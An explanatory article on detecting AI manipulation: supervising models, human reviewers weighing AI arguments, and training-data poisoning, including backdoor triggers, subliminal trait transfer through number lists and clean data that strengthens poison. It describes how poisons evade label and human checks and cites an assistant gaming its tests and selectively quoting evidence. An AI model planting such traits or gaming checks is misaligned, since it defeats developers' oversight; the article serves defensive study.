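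The supervising models read the players' messages, everyone's answers and how much weight each player gave the others' opinions. Given ten rounds at a time, half of them from helpful periods, the best model classified 82% correctly, while GPT-4o did no better than guessing. Given a single round, every model without special training called the assistant harmless every time.

After further training on 50 examples, a small model caught every harmful round but flagged 17.8% of harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of 5.6. If one round in 100 were harmful, about 5% of its flags would be correct. Accuracy improved when an alarm was raised only after several flagged rounds, peaking at about 78%.

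These results may be optimistic. Musaffar and colleagues state that the supervisors couldn't see the right answers to the trivia questions, but the instructions in their appendix include the correct answer in each round's data. If the supervising models received it, they could simply have counted the assistant's mistakes.

The assistant only suggested answers and never sent messages, so the experiment doesn't show whether a persuasive AI could change its supervisor's mind. The researchers also didn't test an assistant that tried to evade the supervisor. A supervising model, like a human reviewer, should probably judge the evidence before reading the other system's account of it.

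### Evidence without a verdict

In *Accountable partial understanding*, Dykstra (2026) warns that a system's plausible explanations can take the place of evidence. Dykstra proposes "decoupled evidence" as a design principle but does not test it. The closest experimental support is the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, in which search results and quotations alone helped people without misleading them.

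The researchers also tried showing people two opposing arguments, one for each verdict. This avoided the harm of showing only a wrong argument, but it also lost the benefit of showing only a right one, possibly because people ignored both arguments.

Their assistant's quotations always matched the web pages they came from, which would have prevented the invented evidence in the RLHF experiment. But the model in that experiment also picked real passages that favoured its wrong answer, and checking quotations against their sources doesn't reveal a misleading selection. If the AI under review is suspected of manipulation, someone else should choose the evidence.

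### Correct answers that people reject

Safeguards against persuasion can also make people reject good advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) calls it "incorrect self-reliance" when someone keeps a wrong answer after receiving correct advice. Hiding the fact-checker's verdict made people less accurate when the fact-checker was right. Those who saw only its evidence were right 79% of the time, compared with 86% for those who also saw its reasoning and verdict.

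*Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) found a similar trade-off when people worked through a problem in steps alongside an AI. This could help when the AI's advice was misleading, but people who made mistakes in those steps sometimes rejected correct final advice.

Treating every disagreement as a sign of deception would be a mistake when the AI is usually the better judge. In the October 2026 study of people and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, always siding with the person would have lowered accuracy.

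Organisations can reduce both errors by recording a reviewer's answers before and after they read the AI's arguments, and using the two sets for different purposes. Suppose a reviewer's first answers differ from an AI's on 60 yes/no items, and the AI is right on 40 of them. After reading its arguments, the reviewer switches to the AI's answer on 32 of those 40, but also on 13 of the 20 where it was wrong. The reviewer now has 39 right answers instead of 20, so the final answers are better for making decisions. But the reviewer still disagrees with only 7 of the AI's 20 wrong answers, so an alarm based on disagreement should use the first answers.

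## Training data that looks clean to people

Reviewers can also look for manipulation before a model exists, by reading the data that its developers plan to train it on. If an attacker has poisoned that data, what a reviewer would notice depends on the kind of change:

- Wrong labels: a photograph of a dog has the label "cat". Anyone who looks at both can see the mistake.
- Altered examples with correct labels: a photograph of a dog has the label "dog" and a small added mark. A reviewer who only checks labels will accept it.
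- Examples whose effect appears only after training: thousands of lists of ordinary numbers give a model a preference that no list mentions.

A list of numbers contains no statement that a person or a model could disagree with, as they could with a wrong label. Any comparison of their judgments therefore has to be based on something other than the single example.

### Labels that a classifier contradicts

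Large datasets have too many labels for people to reread. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe a way to find the doubtful ones:

1. Split the data into parts. Train a classifier on all but one part, and record the probabilities it gives for the part left out. Repeat until every example has probabilities from a classifier that did not train on it. (A classifier that had trained on an example might just repeat its label.)
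2. For each category, take the examples with that label and average the probability that the classifier gives to the category. This average is the category's threshold.
3. For each example, find the categories whose probability reaches their threshold. If there are several, take the most probable one.
4. If that category differs from the label, flag the label as a likely error.

The separate thresholds matter because a classifier may be surer of some categories than of others. Suppose it is on average 90% sure of cats and 50% sure of lynxes, and the method uses these averages as thresholds. If the classifier gives a picture labeled "cat" 40% for cat and 55% for lynx, the method flags the label because only lynx reaches its threshold. If it gives a picture labeled "lynx" 60% for cat and 40% for lynx, the method doesn't flag the label, because cat is more probable but still below its 90% threshold.

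In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used confident learning to estimate how many labels were wrong in each of ten widely used datasets. They flagged that many, starting with those the classifier contradicted most strongly. Five crowdworkers then reviewed each flagged example, or a sample of them in the two largest datasets. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. On average across the ten datasets, the workers confirmed 51% of the flagged labels as errors.

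The table shows six of the datasets. The last two columns are calculated from the published counts under two assumptions: every flag is a false alarm for poisoning, because nobody seems to have planted these errors, and the check would catch every poisoned label.

| Dataset | Labels flagged | Flags confirmed as errors | Highest likelihood ratio, flag alone | Highest ratio, flag confirmed by people |
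|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.0% | 15% | 100 | 667 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 2.8% | 20% | 36 | 185 |
| Small photographs, more categories (CIFAR-100) | 22.4% | 26% | 4.5 | 17 |
| Larger photographs (ImageNet) | 10.9% | 54% | 9 | 17 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 5.2% | 55% | 19 | 34 |
| Sketches (QuickDraw) | 13.5% | 75% | 7 | 10 |

A wrong label in the digits would be a reason to investigate. In the sketches, at least one label in ten is wrong anyway.

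Most wrong labels are accidents. People collect labels automatically or pay crowdworkers to add them, and both methods produce mistakes. Datasets that people checked more carefully generally had fewer. The mistakes tend to be between similar categories. The 2019 paper estimates that 645 ImageNet pictures of missiles have the broader label "projectile". Some are hardly mistakes, since the workers thought that both labels applied to 597 of the 2,916 errors they confirmed in ImageNet. They agreed on one better label for another 1,428.

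A tiger mislabeled by honest mistake is more likely to be called a "cheetah" than a "CD player". A group of labels that are wrong in the same unlikely way therefore deserves more suspicion than the flag alone would justify.

People may also notice errors that confident learning misses. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the CIFAR-10 errors people recognised did not match well with those the method flagged. A dataset owner who shows people only the flagged labels would lose some of the benefit of having people check the data too.

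### Poison that survives a label check

Confident learning assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true category. An attacker can violate this assumption by putting false labels only on examples that share a visible feature. The classifier can then learn to predict the false labels from that feature.

In an experiment in *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) added a white patch to the corner of handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and labelled them all 7. After training, the classifier almost always read new digits from 0 to 4 as 7 when they had the patch. This is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as the patch. A classifier trained on most of this data would probably predict the same false labels for the rest, so confident learning would not flag them, but a person would see at once that a 3 labelled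 7 is wrong.

An attacker can get past the human check as well by leaving the labels correct. This is harder, because the classifier can learn the category from the picture's normal features and ignore the trigger. Clarke and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Turner and colleagues dealt with this by weakening those features. A reviewer might notice that a picture looks slightly damaged, but the change may be too slight to see, as with altered images shown to a finished model. Checking the picture against its label won't reveal the change, though the dataset's owner could find it by comparing the picture with the original file, if they still have it.

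### A preference passed on through numbers

Some training data has nothing visibly wrong with it, even for someone who has the original. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, published in Nature in 2026, Cloud, Le and colleagues report that one model can pass a preference to another through text that has nothing to do with it. They call this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the main experiment:

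1. Instruct a model, the "teacher", to love a particular animal.
2. Have the teacher continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. Discard any answer that contains anything other than three-digit numbers and the marks between them.
4. Take a fresh copy of the original model, the "student", and fine-tune it on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student never receives the instruction about the animal.
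5. Put 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" to the student, 100 times each.

The model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training, and in up to 50.4% after training on numbers from a teacher model that had been told to love wolves. With the training setting from the original study, it named them in 20.8%. A preference for dolphins did not transfer.

After the filter in step 3, a reviewer would find nothing to object to in the data. Ordinary sentences can also pass on a preference. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) describes student models trained on a teacher model's faithful paraphrases of other text. The students' preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins, and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference. A person reading the contradictory text would expect it to weaken the preference, if it had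 any effect.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which changes its answers about animals and slightly changes the numbers it produces. A student that learns to imitate those numbers acquires a similar shift and the preference with it. When the researchers added the student's shift to the original model, that model also favoured the animal, without any training. Undoing the shift in the student removed more than half of the effect.

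### Does the student need the same base model?

Cloud and colleagues found that the transfer occurred only when the two models started from the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts). They proved that, under certain conditions, a small training step on anything the teacher writes moves a student that shares the teacher's starting weights closer to the teacher. Blank and colleagues' explanation fits this finding, because the same preference would change another model's numbers differently.

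Later tests suggest that a shared base matters a lot but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small models that differ in known ways. They compared each student with control students, which had trained on numbers from a model with no added preference. The table shows how often a student gave the target animal a higher probability than every control did and, in those cases, how much higher its probability typically was than its matched control's.

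| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain in those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 points |

A few students with different starting weights gained far more, one of them 61 points. But the strongest of these results often came after training so long that the student's general language ability got worse. A developer would probably notice this decline before noticing the preference.

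The effect also depends on other conditions. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of a small add-on, although Tang and colleagues produced it that way in a small model. It also weakened when the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) changed between training and testing. The student that named wolves in 50.4% of answers did so in 12.9% when the researchers removed the system prompt used in training. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the transfer varied in strength between models and animals. Rewording the prompts in the training data often failed to prevent it.

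Models can pass on more than harmless preferences for animals this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), student models acquired a backdoor and abilities such as counting letters from unrelated data. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student model trained on its own writing, and a judge model with a hidden trait scored that writing. The student acquired the trait from the scores alone, so a reviewer of the training data would find no text from the judge to read.

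### Clean data that strengthens a poison

A developer who suspects a small set of examples might test them by training a model on them alone. Clarke and colleagues show why this can give a false sense of safety. They instructed a teacher model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 number lists for requests that began with the name Michael. A student model trained on these lists never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for requests with other names or no name, the student answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael and never otherwise.

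The extra training time didn't cause this, because training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German. Nor did clean lists alone. The likely reason is that every poisoned example contains both the number task and the name, so training can link the German to either, and it favours the task. The clean examples contain the same task without the hidden trait, which leaves the name as the better explanation. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple statistical model:

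share of the trait learned = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q**n*꜀))

Here *n*ₚ is the number of poisoned examples, *n*꜀ is the number of clean ones, and *q* measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants *a* and *c* measure how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the name, respectively. With their illustrative values (*a* = 50, *c* = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone pass on 3% of the trait. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises this to 76%, while adding unrelated ones leaves it at 3%. The researchers chose the constants, so the closeness of 76% to the measured 72% isn't evidence for the model. The model also can't explain why one student learned the German from about 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data.

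Mixing in clean examples also strengthened the effect of poisoned ones in other kinds of training. With 500 of the patched digits in the training data, the classifier read 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7, although none of the poisoned examples showed those digits. After the researchers added 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4, it misread 60.5% of them. In another experiment, the poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming its tests when instructed that passing them was its only goal. A student model trained on these examples alone gave harmful answers 6.7% of the time under that instruction. When four-fifths of the examples were clean, the rate rose to 15.7% under that instruction but stayed at about 4.5% under a normal one.

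Apart from the digits, these results come from two small language models and data that the researchers built for the purpose. Earlier studies had found that clean data either had no effect on a poison, weakened it or confined it to its trigger. Still, one of the newer results is enough to show that suspect examples may be harmful even if they produce a harmless result on their own.

### Comparing models instead of examples

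Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misbehave. When neither a person nor a model can find anything wrong in any single example, a developer can compare what models do after training on the data. The developer trains two copies of the same base model on the same material, but leaves the suspect examples out of one copy's data. The developer then asks both copies the same questions and flags the suspect examples if the answers differ by more than chance would explain.

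In the German experiment, this comparison would be decisive. A student trained only on clean lists never answers in German, while one trained on the full mixture answers in German 72% of the time when a question mentions Michael. A tester would need no expertise to see the difference. But the comparison works only if the tester keeps the clean lists in both sets and happens to mention Michael.

The wolf experiment has the same problem in a milder form. In 50 answers to questions about favourite animals, the original model would name wolves about 4 times and the strongest student about 25 times. A tester who asked about cities would learn nothing, and one who left out the usual system prompt would see wolves named only about 6 times. A tester also needs several clean students to measure how much harmless training runs differ from each other.

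Open-ended questions help when the tester doesn't know what to look for. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) asked models with a hidden bias questions such as "What's your favourite thing?", and a second model judged whether anything seemed suspicious. It flagged a problem in 100% of evaluations of the biased models and 30% of evaluations of a clean one, a likelihood ratio of about 3.3. The same questions were much less effective at detecting biases that appeared only with a trigger.

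Developers can look for a hidden trait without guessing which question would reveal it by comparing a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) did this on random web text, averaged the difference in activity over the first few words, and converted it into related words. In the study's only subliminal case, a model that had learned to love cats from number lists, those words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Models trained on harmless or harmful subjects left similar traces, so a trace shows what the training taught but not whether anyone meant harm. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces. An attacker's examples would normally be part of a much larger and more varied dataset, where the trace could be too faint to read.

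Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, compare several students of one suspect teacher, and need neither a clean dataset nor a guess about the trait. The teacher writes data for different tasks, such as number lists, news summaries and mathematics. Each dataset trains a separate copy of the base model, and the researchers record how the weights change. Every task needs different skills, but the hidden trait should change the weights in much the same way each time. They therefore look for the direction

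*û* ∝ *S*⁻¹ Δ̄

where Δ̄ is the average change in the weights and *S* describes how the changes vary between tasks. Multiplying by *S*⁻¹ roughly divides each part of the average by its variance. Suppose that in three students a skill changes the weights by 1, 10 and 19 units, and a trait changes them by 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1. The skill has the larger average (10 against 2), but dividing by the variance gives about 0.2 for the skill and 300 for the trait.

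In tests with ten tasks, removing this direction from a student suppressed its preference for an animal without harming its performance on the task. Amplifying the direction was more useful for detection. The model began to mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France, so a person could identify the trait without knowing it beforehand.

The method always returns some direction, even if the teacher has no hidden trait, so someone still has to interpret the result. Egan and colleagues tested it on only one base model, with a teacher that had the same instruction for every task. They did not test backdoors, which might not affect every student in the same way.

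These comparisons require repeated training, which is practical for a short fine-tuning run but hardly for the whole training of a large model. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests keeping a record of where data came from and testing the teacher model that wrote it. This takes fewer resources and may be enough when the teacher has an obvious preference. The record can also help show whether anyone intended to pass on that preference. A teacher's preference can reach a student without anyone planning it, so a difference between two students is a reason to examine the teacher before accusing the person who supplied the data.
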